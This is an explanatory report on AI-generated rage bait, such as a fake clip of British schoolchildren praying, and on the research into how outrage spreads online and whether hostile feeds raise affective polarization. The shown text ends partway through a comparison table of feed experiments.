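# Outrage provocation with generative AI, and which countermeasures work

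## What is outrage provocation?

Outrage provocation means deliberately using content or staged events to make people morally angry, in order to gain attention, money or political effect. On social media it usually takes the form of rage bait, posts meant to anger people into reacting. Generative AI, software that produces text, images and video from a short written request, has made such posts easy to produce.

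One well-documented case began in Britain in early November 2025 with a 15-second clip in the style of security-camera footage. It shows a scene that never happened, in which twelve children in school uniform kneel on prayer mats while a teacher in a headscarf leads them in repeating "Allahu Akbar". Malashenko (2025), in *Video of Children Practicing Muslim Prayer In Classroom*, an article for the fact-checking site Lead Stories, found a copy on Facebook from 6 November and a blurrier one on X the next day, with a caption about the indoctrination of "young, white children" that ended "This has to stop." The teacher sits down on a chair that does not exist, and two children get up from a rug that is only big enough for one. Three academics told the British fact-checking charity Full Fact that AI had probably produced the clip, and one of them classed it as rage bait.

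Murphy-Robledo reports in *The 'rage-bait' era*, an article for the Independent, that prominent right-wing accounts picked up the clip. The earliest copy Murphy-Robledo found was on a Facebook account that promised an "unfiltered perspective" on the UK and posted many AI videos, including fake protesters and fake street interviews. Nobody has identified the account's owner. By 17 November the clip had hundreds of thousands of views on Facebook and had reached Australia, as Elmas (2025) reported in *Viral video of kids being taught Islamic prayer is AI*. Murphy-Robledo connects the clip's timing with the asylum crackdown of Shabana Mahmood, the home secretary, but the clip appeared about ten days before Demony (2025) covered that plan in *Britain announces largest asylum policy overhaul in modern times*. The maker was drawing on an immigration debate already under way, and people were still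 sharing the clip when the plan was announced.

### Outrage, rage bait and influence operations

Moral outrage is anger or disgust at a perceived moral violation, combined with a wish to blame or punish someone. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues used a close version of this definition to label tweets in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*. In their version, a person expresses outrage when they feel emotions such as anger, disgust and contempt at a perceived violation of their own morals, and blame someone or want someone punished. A post that expresses only fear or grief is therefore negative but not an expression of outrage. When Brady and colleagues ran an outrage detector and a general negativity detector on the same 26,000 tweets, the results had a correlation of only 0.11, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

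"Rage bait" is the popular name for content that aims at this emotion. Oxford University Press named it Word of the Year on 1 December 2025, after a public vote by more than 30,000 people, and reported that use of the term had tripled in twelve months (*The Oxford Word of the Year 2025 is rage bait*, 2025). The term's first known online use, in 2002, described a driver's reaction when another driver flashed their lights to get past. The older term "clickbait" refers to content that exploits curiosity. Oxford University Press also lists "rage-farming", which means steadily posting rage bait to build anger and engagement over time. This term fits the Facebook account behind the classroom clip better than the idea of a single prank.

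The definition of outrage provocation includes the author's intention, which readers can only guess at. In *From Detection to Characterization*, a study of Japanese posts on X, Qi, Ito and colleagues (2026) asked two people to judge independently whether each of 200 posts was rage bait. The two considered whether the author seemed to want to anger readers, whether the post angered them personally, and whether it would anger others. They agreed on 78.5% of the posts. Random guessing would have produced agreement on about half, so their agreement was a little over halfway between chance and perfect. That is good enough for studying posts in bulk but would be a weak basis for deleting any particular post.

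An influence operation is an organized and usually covert effort to shape what a public believes, feels or does. Such operations often use rage bait, but they can also use flattery, forged documents or dull fake news sites. Rage bait also appears outside influence operations, for example when a teenager posts one infuriating video.

### What provocation is not

Provocateurs can cause outrage without lying, by putting a new caption on real material. *The devout Muslim making a living from Islamophobic AI slop* (Bureau of Investigative Journalism, 2026) describes a Facebook page that reposted real video of London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, at a public Ramadan meal and labeled it a "colonisation event". The Journal, an Irish news site, checked the story behind genuine footage of schoolchildren visiting a mosque in Belgium. The man who first posted it said death threats had made him take it down, even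 though the group that organized the trip had also taken part in a synagogue visit to promote mutual respect. Provocateurs also commonly mix real and AI-generated material. *FAKE AI Video Shows Dutch School Children Praying In Mosque* (Malashenko, 2026) traces a clip about supposedly compulsory mosque visits to a 2014 photograph of a voluntary school trip, which someone had animated with AI.

Fact-checking therefore addresses only part of the problem, and some viewers do not much care whether a video is real. Murphy-Robledo found that an influencer with 3.5 million subscribers had commented under a fake video of a mother of seven living on welfare. The influencer wrote that it was probably AI, "but if it's not, those are your seven choices, not mine."

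A provocateur also doesn't need to change anyone's mind. Byline Times (2025) describes a British Facebook page that urged its followers to post "I back Boris 100%", in support of the politician Boris Johnson, because "it's driving Remainers crazy". The page aimed to irritate Remainers, the people who had wanted Britain to stay in the European Union, and did not try to persuade them. *Oxford University Press names 'rage bait' as 2025 word of the year* (Associated Press, 2025) quotes a remark that the maker of rage bait "will bask in the millions, quite often, of comments". A study that measures only changes in opinion could therefore miss a successful provocation.

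Hate speech, which attacks people for belonging to a group, overlaps with rage bait, and much of the anti-Muslim material above is both. But people also write hateful things for a sympathetic audience without meaning to bait anyone, and a post can be bait without containing slurs. A filter for abusive words would miss one of the Japanese examples on which all of Qi and colleagues' raters agreed, which reads only that people who call themselves neither right-wing nor left-wing are almost always right-wing, followed by "I wonder why."

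### Who does it, and for what

Money is the most obvious motive. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism interviewed the man behind the page that had mocked Khan's Ramadan meal. He is a devout Muslim in Pakistan who also runs accounts that share Quran verses, and he said this page alone earned him about $1,500 a month through Meta's payments to creators. "We have no interest in news," he said. He claimed that his English was too poor to follow the videos, but the reporters doubted that he could have missed what the pictures showed. *Hate for profit* (2025), by ISD, a research organization that studies extremism, describes the same business on a larger scale. It links 89 Facebook pages and 39 groups, with a total of 1.6 million followers, to a network in Sri Lanka. Nearly all of them posted against migration, but a few occasionally shared something in favor of it, which is hard to explain by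 conviction. *Paid actors, AI writing* (Tani, 2026) describes a version run from within the United States, with paid actors and AI-written scripts.

Others act to support a domestic cause, but their posts can harm it. During the US government shutdown of autumn 2025, which delayed food benefits, an Instagram user posted an AI video of a furious woman announcing that she would walk out of a shop without paying. The user told Murphy-Robledo that they received food benefits and wanted to build empathy for other recipients. One version of the video got 4.4 million views. Many commenters sneered at the woman, and Fox News included the video in a story about benefit recipients threatening to ransack stores.

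States are the third kind of provocateur and the one researchers have watched longest. ISD notes more than a decade of work on hostile states that stir up division in Britain and elsewhere. A government that wants to divide a rival country can fund the posts itself and doesn't need them to earn money. Which remedies could work therefore depends on the provocateur's motive. Ending payments to creators could ruin the man in Pakistan but leave an intelligence service unaffected. Viewers see the same sort of post whatever the motive. In *Anti-immigration AI videos traced to overseas fakers, BBC finds*, Spring gives the example of a page called "Great British People" that claimed to be from Yorkshire.

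### From post to effect

A post can harm society through a chain of events that can break at any step. Someone makes the post, and a platform distributes it, typically through engagement-based ranking, which orders a feed by predicted clicks, replies, shares and viewing time. A person scrolling past notices it and reacts with a feeling, and perhaps with a reply or a share. These reactions spread the post to more people, both directly and by raising its rank. Some of the people who saw it may then feel or behave differently toward a group of people.

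Hostile reactions can help a post spread as much as friendly ones if the ranking system counts replies. Such a system would have counted the replies of two local councillors, one Green and one Labour, who argued with posts from the Sri Lankan network, even though one of them repeatedly accused the accounts of being bots.

The five families of defense act at different links:

| Defense | What it involves | Where it acts |
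|---|---|---|
| Prebunking, or inoculation | Warning people of a manipulation technique and showing them a weak example before they meet it | Between noticing and reacting |
| Humor | Meeting the provocation with a joke | The feeling, and the tone of the replies |
| Civility norms | Setting expectations for how people argue, and counterspeech: public replies meant to reduce hostile speech | The replies |
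| Friction | A step, delay or limit that makes posting or sharing slower or harder | Between reacting and spreading |
| Changes to promotion and pay | Ranking feeds differently, for instance in favor of bridging content, which people on opposing sides both value; ending payments for rage bait | Distribution and, through money, the decision to make the post |

A defense can work at its own link without changing anything further along. Viewers might learn to recognize the classroom clip as bait but still think no better of Muslims than before. A platform might halve the clip's audience without teaching anyone to recognize the next one. Studies therefore need to measure separately what people recognize, what they do and how they feel about opponents. A person who has learned to distrust all video will reject the real mosque visit along with the fake classroom, so the useful skill is discernment,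 the ability to tell manipulative or false content from ordinary or true content.

### Measuring feelings toward opponents

Most research on the last link concerns affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own political side and toward the other side. Iyengar, Lelkes and colleagues point out in *The Origins and Consequences of Affective Polarization in the United States* (2019) that this gap can grow while disagreement over policy shrinks. Researchers usually measure it with the feeling thermometer, a survey question that asks people to rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The gap is the rating of one's own party minus the rating of the other. In the American National Election Study, a long-running survey, the average gap rose from 22.64 points in 1978 to 40.87 in 2016, mainly because people grew colder toward the other party. *Americans' views of the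 opposite party have declined even further* (Good Authority, 2025) reports another increase in the 2024 data.

The gap can narrow even if people feel no warmer toward the other party. Between 2012 and 2016, it narrowed only because people had cooled toward their own. Good studies therefore report both ratings. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Americans who had talked with a chatbot rated the other side 4.3 points warmer than before and their own side about 1 point colder. The gap fell from 53.4 to 47.2 among Democrats and from 45.1 to 39.9 among Republicans, mostly because people rated the other side more warmly. The thermometer also captures only what people are willing to say, so some researchers observe their behavior. In one experiment that Iyengar and colleagues review, participants chose between two applicants for a scholarship, and about 80% of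 each party's supporters picked the applicant from their own party. A question about parties would also miss much of the effect the classroom clip could have, since the clip targeted Muslims.

An invented example shows how large such effects are. Suppose a researcher recruits 4,000 users of a social network and hides rage bait from a randomly chosen half for two weeks. Afterward, people with the ordinary feed rate the other party at 28 on average, and people with the cleaned feed rate it at 30. Both groups rate their own party at 72, so the gap between the parties is 44 points in the first group and 42 in the second. If the standard deviation (SD), the usual spread of a measure across people, is 20 points, the effect is 2 divided by 20, or 0.1 SD. That would move a person from the middle of the ordinary-feed group to a rating warmer than about 54% of that group. The effect is small, but it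 equals about four years of growth in the American gap, which widened by about half a point a year between 1978 and 2016.

Measuring effects in SDs also lets researchers compare outcomes. If the cleaned feed cut angry replies from 5 a week to 4, with an SD of 5, the effect on behavior would be 0.2 SD, twice the effect on feeling. The margin of error on the thermometer difference depends on sample size. It is about 1.2 points either way with 2,000 people in each group, but with 200 in each it would be about 4, and the researcher could not distinguish the 2-point effect from chance.

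### Three kinds of experiment

In a survey experiment, researchers show people a post or message and question them straight afterward. Such studies are cheap and precise, but because every participant is shown the material, they don't test whether it would otherwise have reached them or held their attention. They also measure only feelings and intentions in the first few minutes after exposure.

A simulated feed is an imitation social network in which participants scroll, like and share. Brady and colleagues ran two experiments with 240 people in a mock version of Twitter. Researchers using a simulated feed control everything on the screen and can observe participants' choices as well as their opinions, but they cannot provide a real audience of friends who might be impressed or appalled.

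A field experiment is a randomized test on people using a real service in ordinary life. For years, running one on a social media platform mostly required the platform's cooperation. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes a method that doesn't. Software reordered the X feeds of 1,256 participants as they browsed during the 2024 US presidential campaign, using a language model to identify posts that expressed partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes. Seeing more or fewer of these posts for ten days shifted participants' feelings toward the other party by about 2 points on the feeling thermometer. Random assignment makes it clear that the reordering caused the shift, and the participants were using their own feeds. But changing one person's feed leaves everyone else's unchanged, so this design cannot show what would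 happen if a platform changed the ranking for all its users at once.

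## Why does outrage spread?

Outrage spreads through a social network in three ways. People share posts that express it, they learn from likes and from the people around them to express more of it, and ranking systems show the most provocative posts to a larger audience. The evidence on sharing is the most disputed because much of it comes from counting words in old posts. The research on learning and ranking includes experiments.

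### People share it

The best-known estimate is that each word in a political tweet that is both moral and emotional goes with about 20% more sharing. It comes from *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (Brady, Wills and colleagues, 2017), which analyzed 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. The researchers counted how often each tweet used any of 159 words, such as "hate", that appear in both a dictionary of moral language and a dictionary of emotional language. After they adjusted for the author's follower count and a few other features, each additional word went with 19% more retweets on gun control, 17% more on same-sex marriage and 24% more on climate change. Purely moral words, such as "duty", made a detectable difference only on climate change, of 4%. For purely emotional words, such as "fear", the difference ranged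 from none on gun control to 15% on same-sex marriage.

These percentages compound. Suppose a tweet with no moral-emotional words would get 10 retweets on average. At 20% per word, one such word raises the average to 12, two raise it to 14.4 and four to 20.7, about double. But at least 70% of the tweets on each topic got no retweets, so a 20% increase would add almost nothing to most tweets. Accounts that already have an audience, or that post in bulk, therefore gain the most from the effect.

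The finding is about moral emotion in general, of which outrage is one form. Most people tweeting about same-sex marriage at the time supported it, often using the hashtag #lovewins. On that topic, each positive moral-emotional word was associated with 92% more retweets, and each negative one with 13% fewer. On climate change, negative words were associated with more retweets, and positive ones made no clear difference. Sadness was associated with less sharing on all three topics. On gun control and climate change, moral-emotional words also increased sharing more among the tweet author's political allies than among opponents. That looks more like rallying supporters than provoking the other side.

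Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, raised a more basic objection. They repeated the analysis on six other sets of tweets, on subjects including COVID-19, Brexit and the #MeToo movement. Before they added controls, moral-emotional words predicted more sharing in only two of the six. In the #MeToo tweets, each such word was associated with 9% less sharing. They then tested a deliberately absurd theory, that tweets spread because they contain the letters X, Y and Z. The number of these letters predicted more sharing in four of the six sets, and in five it predicted sharing better than the number of moral-emotional words alone did. In very large datasets, almost anything can correlate with retweets. Results also depended on defensible choices, such as which controls to include and whether to drop the most popular tweets. Varying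 these choices produced positive, negative and null results for moral-emotional words. Burton and colleagues still left open the possibility that the effect is real, and noted that laboratory work seems to support it.

Two later projects answer part of this objection. *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (Brady, Rathje and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with the original study, tested 849,266 messages using an analysis registered in advance. It found 15% more sharing per word. Pooling 27 studies from five laboratories gave 12%, with a margin of error from 6% to 19%. At 12%, the four words that doubled the retweets in the example above would raise them from 10 to only about 16. *Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data* (Cheng, Rice and colleagues, 2025) replaced the word lists with a language model and reanalyzed all nine datasets from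 the 2017 study and its critics. Moral content went with more retweets in seven of them. This study measured moral content of any kind, so the size of its effects can't be compared with the original 20%. Together, the two projects make a chance result unlikely, but they show only a correlation, and the average effect is smaller than 20% and varies a great deal by topic.

Naming the other political side is much more strongly associated with sharing than using moral-emotional words. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) analyzed 2,730,215 Facebook and Twitter posts by American news outlets and members of Congress. Each word referring to the opposing camp, such as a politician's name or a label like "left-wing", was associated with 67% higher odds of sharing on average, about 6.7 times as strong an association as for a moral-emotional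 word. The association was stronger in posts by politicians than in posts by news outlets, and reached 180% per word for Republican members of Congress on Twitter.

On Facebook, each word for conservatives in a liberal outlet's post more than tripled the expected number of "angry" reactions, and each word for liberals in a conservative outlet's post raised it by 83%. Laughing reactions also rose steeply, so some of this sharing is mockery. Some of it is just news. One of the most shared posts in the sample, with 82,886 shares, was a liberal outlet's announcement that President Trump had been impeached, which counts as a post about the out-group but contains no hostile words. *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption* (Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) used 43,932 news headlines to try to get beyond such correlations. It found that the two effects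 add together, so a headline that is negative and also names a group gains from both.

Sharing is also a poor guide to what people do next. In a study of more than 1.2 million posts that linked to Change.org petitions, outrage helped the posts spread but did not reliably bring signatures, according to PsyPost's *Moral outrage spreads petitions online but doesn't always inspire people to sign*.

### People learn to express it

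If outraged posts get more likes and shares, the people who write them may learn to express more outrage. Brady and colleagues tested this idea in their 2021 study of social learning. They distinguished learning from rewards, where people repeat whatever earned likes, from learning from norms, where people copy how others in their network talk, even without a reward.

They ran their outrage detector over 12.7 million tweets, the tweet histories of 7,331 users. About half of these users had tweeted about the 2018 Senate hearings on Brett Kavanaugh, a Supreme Court nominee accused of sexual assault. The rest, who were less political on the whole, had tweeted about a passenger whom United Airlines had removed by force from an overbooked plane.

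The effect of rewards was consistent but small. When the likes and shares for a user's outraged tweets doubled, the user expressed 2–3% more outrage the next day they tweeted, or about 51 outraged tweets instead of 50. The researchers note that these increases could add up over time, or could be larger for politicians, whose feedback can far more than double. The effect was weaker in people who had been tweeting for longer, perhaps because they had already learned which tweets get likes and shares. When the researchers repeated the analysis for negative tweets in general, the effect was smaller among the political users and absent among the others, so rewards seem to affect outrage more than other negative expression.

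The evidence on norms came from users' networks. People in more ideologically extreme networks expressed more outrage, even after the researchers adjusted for the users' own extremity. They also responded less to likes, as one would expect if they could already see from their feeds what is acceptable. But users choose whom to follow, so angry people may seek out other angry people, and tweet histories alone can't separate that from learning.

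The two experiments were designed to separate the effect of seeing outrage from the effect of getting likes for it. In each, 120 people scrolled through 12 tweets from what they were told was their new network. Half of them saw nine tweets that expressed outrage, and the other half saw none. Everyone then chose 30 times between an outraged and a neutral tweet to "post", and was told to collect as many likes as possible. The first choice came before any likes, so it could reflect only what participants had seen in the feed. In the first experiment, those who had seen mostly outrage chose an outraged tweet by odds of about five to one, while the others leaned toward the neutral one. After that, outraged tweets earned more likes on average, and both groups chose them more and more often. The likes had a weaker effect on the group that had already picked up the norm from the feed.

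In the second experiment, participants got more likes for posting the kind of tweet their feed had contained. Those rewarded for neutral tweets learned to post them at least as readily as the others learned to post outrage. This learning therefore increases outrage because real networks tend to reward it, not because the learning process itself favors anger.

These experiments show that people can learn outrage in both ways, but the setting was artificial. The researchers told participants to seek likes and had them choose from ready-made tweets. They also measured only the outrage people expressed. Someone who has learned that outrage earns likes may post it without feeling very angry. Users also tend to overestimate how outraged others are, so some may be conforming to a norm that hardly exists.

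### Ranking promotes it

A ranking system affects both sharing and learning, because it determines how many people see a post and therefore how many can like it. It can promote anger even if it wasn't designed to. Suppose a platform gives each post one point per predicted like and five per predicted reply. For every thousand viewers, a photograph of a village fair is predicted to get 50 likes and 2 replies, scoring 60. A post sneering at villagers is predicted to get 20 likes and 20 replies, most of them furious, scoring 120. The sneering post goes to the top of the feed, where it collects more replies.

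*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) checked whether Twitter's ranking worked this way in practice. It compared the tweets the algorithm selected for each participant with those the same person would have seen in a chronological feed, and asked participants about both. The algorithm's selection contained more emotionally charged tweets and more hostility toward political opponents. Participants said these tweets made them feel worse about the other side.

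Participants also did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm chose for them, which undermines the common defense that ranking gives people what they want. People reply to posts that annoy them as well as posts they enjoy, and a system trained on replies can't distinguish the two. An alternative feed built from what participants said they wanted to see contained less anger and hostility, but it may also have reinforced echo chambers, since participants tended to want fewer posts from the opposing political side. The audit covers one platform as it worked in 2023 and compares two feeds at a single moment, so it can't show how years of ranked feeds affect the people who write the posts.

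A field experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, shows why a platform might leave such material in place. The researchers gave participants a browser extension that, for a randomly chosen group, hid toxic (rude or abusive) posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. That group spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer advertisements. Abusive content therefore earned the platforms money, intentionally or not. What the group wrote also became less toxic, which fits the idea that people copy the tone around them. Toxicity differs from outrage, though, because an insult may involve no moral claim.

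### Outrage helps false news, and accuracy is not the point

Because outrage spreads so well, it is useful to people who make false news. In *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online*, McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues (2024) examined more than a million links on Facebook and 44,529 tweets. They mostly classified links as misinformation or trustworthy news by the quality of the website they led to. They counted "angry" reactions on Facebook and looked for outrage in the replies on Twitter. Links to low-quality sites drew more anger on both platforms. On Twitter, the odds of an outraged reply were 1.35 to 2.66 times as high for these links as for links to trustworthy sites, depending on the dataset.

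Links that caused outrage also got more shares, whether the source was good or bad. On Twitter, this result is hard to interpret because a widely shared tweet reaches more people who might reply angrily, so sharing could cause outrage as well as the reverse. An experiment avoided this problem by showing 730 Americans 20 headlines each, which fact-checkers had rated true or false and the researchers had chosen to cause either a lot of outrage or little. Participants were more willing to share the high-outrage headlines, and the difference was about the same for true and false ones. This is better evidence than the retweet counts that outrage itself makes people want to share, although the experiment measured only what people said they would share.

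Another 745 people judged whether the same kind of headlines were accurate. On average, they could tell true headlines from false ones, and outrage made no detectable difference to how well they did. The margin of error was wide, so a moderate effect in either direction is possible. Still, the experiment does not support the idea that angry people share falsehoods because anger makes them worse at judging accuracy.

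Outrage may also spread because people share links that anger them without reading them first. In the Facebook data, links with more angry reactions were also shared more often by people who had not clicked on them. This association was stronger for misinformation than for trustworthy news. The difference was clear among 2017 links posted by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian influence operation, but slight in two later datasets. This evidence is limited because both measures are counts, so a link that more people see will collect more of both. Other emotional reactions, including "love", were also associated with more unread sharing, so the pattern may not be specific to anger.

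McLoughlin and colleagues conclude that outrageous misinformation may be hard to counter with appeals to accuracy, such as a prompt asking users to consider whether a headline is true before they share it. Such a prompt helps people who want to share accurate news but aren't paying attention. It is of little use to someone who shares a story to show loyalty to a group or to condemn a wrong. If the story turns out to be false, that person can say that it would have been outrageous if true. The influencer who thought a video of a mother on welfare was probably AI, and condemned the mother anyway, reasoned in much the same way. The researchers inferred this weakness from people's motives and did not test a prompt, so there is reason to doubt that accuracy appeals work on this kind of content, but no proof that they fail.

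### How common is rage bait, and what does it attract?

Nearly all of this research deals with posts that express or cause outrage, whether or not they were meant to provoke it. In September 2026, Qi and colleagues published one of the few large studies of rage bait itself, using Japanese posts on X from October 2022 to June 2023. Their detector flagged 6.42% of 17.4 million posts that people had reposted, and 2.45% of 34.5 million posts that had received at least one reply or quote (a repost with the user's own comment added). Rage bait was therefore uncommon even among posts that had attracted some attention. Party politics, vaccines, gender and discrimination, and quarrels over people's conduct made up 52% of the content of flagged posts, compared with 15% of the content of other posts.

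The flagged posts gained likes at about the same rate as other posts and reposts slightly faster, after adjustment for the author's number of followers. Their replies and quotes grew clearly faster, starting in the first few hours and continuing days later. A second program, which looked for emotions, found anger in 27% of the replies to flagged posts and 4% of the replies to others. For quotes, the figures were 36% and 6%. One would expect this pattern from posts made to start arguments.

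The reliability of these figures depends on the detector, which was right about 84% of the time on a test set of 2,000 posts, half of them rage bait. But the answers counted as correct came from a language model, and human raters agreed with it on only about 75% of a sample of 200. The score is also a poor guide to how the detector performs on ordinary feeds, where rage bait is rare. In a random sample of 20,000 fairly popular posts, the language model classed about 4 in every 100 as rage bait. The samples differ, so only a rough estimate is possible, but at the 86% detection rate from the test, the detector would catch between 3 and 4 of those. If it flags more than 6 in every 100 posts, nearly half of its flags are false alarms.

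Even with a perfect detector, the study could not show whether baiting caused the extra replies. Most of the unflagged posts were about subjects such as hobbies, sport and daily life, which give people little to argue about. A calm post on vaccines might also draw more replies than a post about a hobby, and Qi and colleagues did not compare baiting and calm posts on the same subject. The link with angry replies also partly reflects how posts were labeled, because the language model was told to consider whether a post was likely to anger readers when deciding if it was rage bait. To measure the effect of baiting, researchers would have to show readers, at random, either a provocative or a plain version of the same message.

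## Does outrage in the feed make people more hostile?

Hostile political posts make people angrier while they scroll, and in one carefully designed experiment they also made people slightly colder toward the other party. These findings don't show that such posts caused the long rise in affective polarization. Anger can pass without changing what someone thinks of their opponents, and a small shift over a week or two is weak evidence about a trend that goes back to the 1970s.

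### Anger in the moment

In spring 2021, Oldemburgo de Mello, Cheung and Inzlicht sent 252 American Twitter users five short surveys a day for a week (*Twitter (X) use predicts substantial changes in well-being, polarization, sense of belonging*, 2024). Each survey asked whether they had used Twitter in the past half hour, and how angry, disgusted and repulsed they had felt in that time. When people had used Twitter, their combined score for these three emotions was 0.19 SD higher than when they hadn't, after adjusting for their answers to the previous survey. For comparison, meeting someone in person was associated with a 0.15 SD rise in well-being. Affective polarization was also higher after they had used Twitter, but only by 0.03 SD.

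Outrage was higher when people had gone to Twitter for information, which suggests that news was part of the cause. But the surveys can't show which came first, because someone already angry about a news story may open Twitter to read more about it. The surveys also covered every kind of Twitter use, so they can't isolate the effect of outraged posts.

### Reordering the feed

Random assignment can separate these possibilities, and the experiment that reordered X feeds during the 2024 campaign used it. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues first reported the results in 2024 in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, and *Science* published the final version in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

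Participants installed an extension, a small program that runs inside a web browser. Whenever they opened X's "For You" feed, the extension sent the posts to the researchers' server before showing them. A language model picked out the political posts and checked each one for eight attitudes:

- dislike of the other party
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for partisan violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
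- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- social distrust
- a wish to keep one's distance from opponents
- biased judgment of political facts

A post that expressed at least four of the eight counted as hostile. Such posts made up about 11% of what participants saw before the experiment changed their feeds.

The researchers ran two experiments side by side, each with a control group whose feed stayed the same. In one, with 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91%. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts that matched the participant's politics, which raised exposure by 23%. The study lasted ten days. The researchers used the first three to record people's usual responses, and the extension altered feeds for the remaining seven.

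The researchers placed short questions in the feed to measure emotions as they arose. People who saw fewer hostile posts rated their anger about 5 points lower than the control group on a scale from 0 to 100, and their sadness nearly 4 points lower. People who saw more hostile posts rated both emotions higher by similar amounts. These changes are mild, since 0 meant no anger at all and 25 meant "a little". Calm and excitement did not change detectably.

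In a survey after the experiment, people reported how often they had felt various emotions while reading social media that week, and the groups' answers did not clearly differ. Piccardi and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the emotional effects were short-lived. Another possibility is that people don't remember very well how often a feed annoyed them.

The effect on feelings toward opponents was still detectable the day after the experiment ended. People who had seen fewer hostile posts rated the other party's supporters 2.11 points warmer than their control group did, and people who had seen more rated them 2.48 points colder. Democrats and Republicans reacted similarly. The margins of error are wide, from about 0.2 to 4.1 points for the warming and 0.2 to 4.8 for the cooling, so the true effects could be negligible or nearly twice as large as estimated.

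Oddly, adding a few hostile posts had about as large an effect as removing nearly all of them. The extension inserted about 5 a day for the typical participant in one experiment and demoted about 22 a day in the other. The inserted posts may have had a stronger effect individually, because they suited the reader's politics and, according to ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart*, scored higher for hostility. But the margins of error are wide, so the two effects may not be equal, and the experiments don't show how the effect grows with the number of posts.

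Participants probably didn't just give the answers they thought the researchers wanted. About 74% reported no change in their experience of X, and others guessed at changes the researchers hadn't made.

The experiment is strong evidence about partisan hostility but only indirect evidence about outrage. A post could count as hostile without expressing anger, for example by arguing that the other party's voters can't be trusted and should be kept out of power. The fake classroom clip would probably have scored low, because it attacks a religious group and mentions no party. In an exploratory analysis, three of the eight attitudes predicted colder feelings by the end of the study: dislike of the other party, opposition to cooperation, and biased judgment of facts.

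It is less clear whether a platform would lose business by demoting such posts. The 2024 report found no significant change in time spent on X or in rates of liking and sharing. In the published version, according to ScienceBlog, people who saw fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and saw and liked fewer posts, but reacted slightly more often to the ones they did see.

### Switching the algorithm on and off

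Another experiment on X changed people's opinions but not their affective polarization. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. The feed was either X's algorithmic one or a chronological one, which showed posts only from accounts they followed. Some of the 4,965 people who finished the study had to switch feeds, while others stayed on the one they already used.

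People who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed moved toward conservative positions. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely than those who stayed to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Across all the questions on policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 SD. On a combined measure of party loyalty and affective polarization, the difference was 0.004 SD, far too small to distinguish from zero. Switching from the algorithmic to the chronological feed changed neither opinions nor feelings.

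Gauthier and colleagues trace this asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed more posts by political activists and fewer by news outlets, and people who switched to it began to follow more conservative activists. Anyone who later returned to a chronological feed would still see posts from those accounts. An experiment that only turns an algorithm off can therefore miss an effect that began years earlier. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also have differed from other users in ways the researchers could not measure.

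This explanation doesn't account for the result on affective polarization, because turning the algorithm on didn't raise it either. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that feelings about parties are too rigid to change much in a short time, but they acknowledge that Piccardi and colleagues changed them in a week, so this can't be the whole explanation. The results more likely differ because the two teams altered different content. X's algorithm changes many things at once, and promoted entertainment as well as activists. Piccardi and colleagues altered only the position and number of hostile posts, and in one experiment they removed nearly all of them from view.

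### Paying people to leave

Paying people to stop using a platform is a more drastic way to take outrage out of their feeds. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, did this with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the US presidential election. A randomly chosen 27% received $150 for staying off for six weeks, and the rest received $25 for staying off for one. To measure affective polarization, the researchers compared how favorably people viewed each party's supporters and candidates and how smart they thought people in each party were. Leaving Facebook lowered this measure by 0.031 SD and leaving Instagram by 0.030 SD. Neither effect was statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they tested.

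An earlier experiment paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Allcott and colleagues report that leaving reduced affective polarization by 0.06 SD, which was also not significant, and polarization on issues by 0.10 SD, which was significant. They found no such effect on issues in 2020. One reason they suggest is that a presidential campaign exposes people to politics whether or not they use Facebook.

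People who leave a platform give up much more than outrage. Those who left Facebook in 2020 also knew less about recent news. About a quarter of the time they saved went to Instagram, other social apps and news apps, where they may still have seen plenty that made them angry. The participants were also unusual. Facebook showed invitations to 10.6 million users, but fewer than 20,000 were willing to leave for the money and met the study's other conditions.

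The effect of leaving may even reverse in some places. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues cite a Facebook experiment among Bosnians, Serbs and Croats in which the people who left ended up more polarized than those who stayed. They suggest that the effect may depend on how segregated a person's contacts are online compared with offline. Facebook could be one of the few places where someone in a town with only one ethnic group comes across the others. *Testing the Causal Impact of Social Media Reduction Around the Globe*, by Rathje, Asimovic and colleagues, describes a plan for a much broader test, in which people in 23 countries would cut down on social media for two weeks.

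### Why the results differ

| Experiment | What changed | Length of change | Participants | Effect on feelings about the parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piccardi and colleagues, fewer hostile posts | 91% less exposure to hostile posts on X | 1 week | Democrats and Republicans who saw political posts on X and used it on a computer | 2.1 points warmer toward the other party |
| Piccardi and colleagues, more hostile posts | 23% more exposure to hostile posts on X | 1 week | As above | 2.5 points colder toward the other party |
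| Gauthier and colleagues | The whole feed on X, algorithmic or chronological | About 7 weeks | People who used X at least several times a month | None detected |
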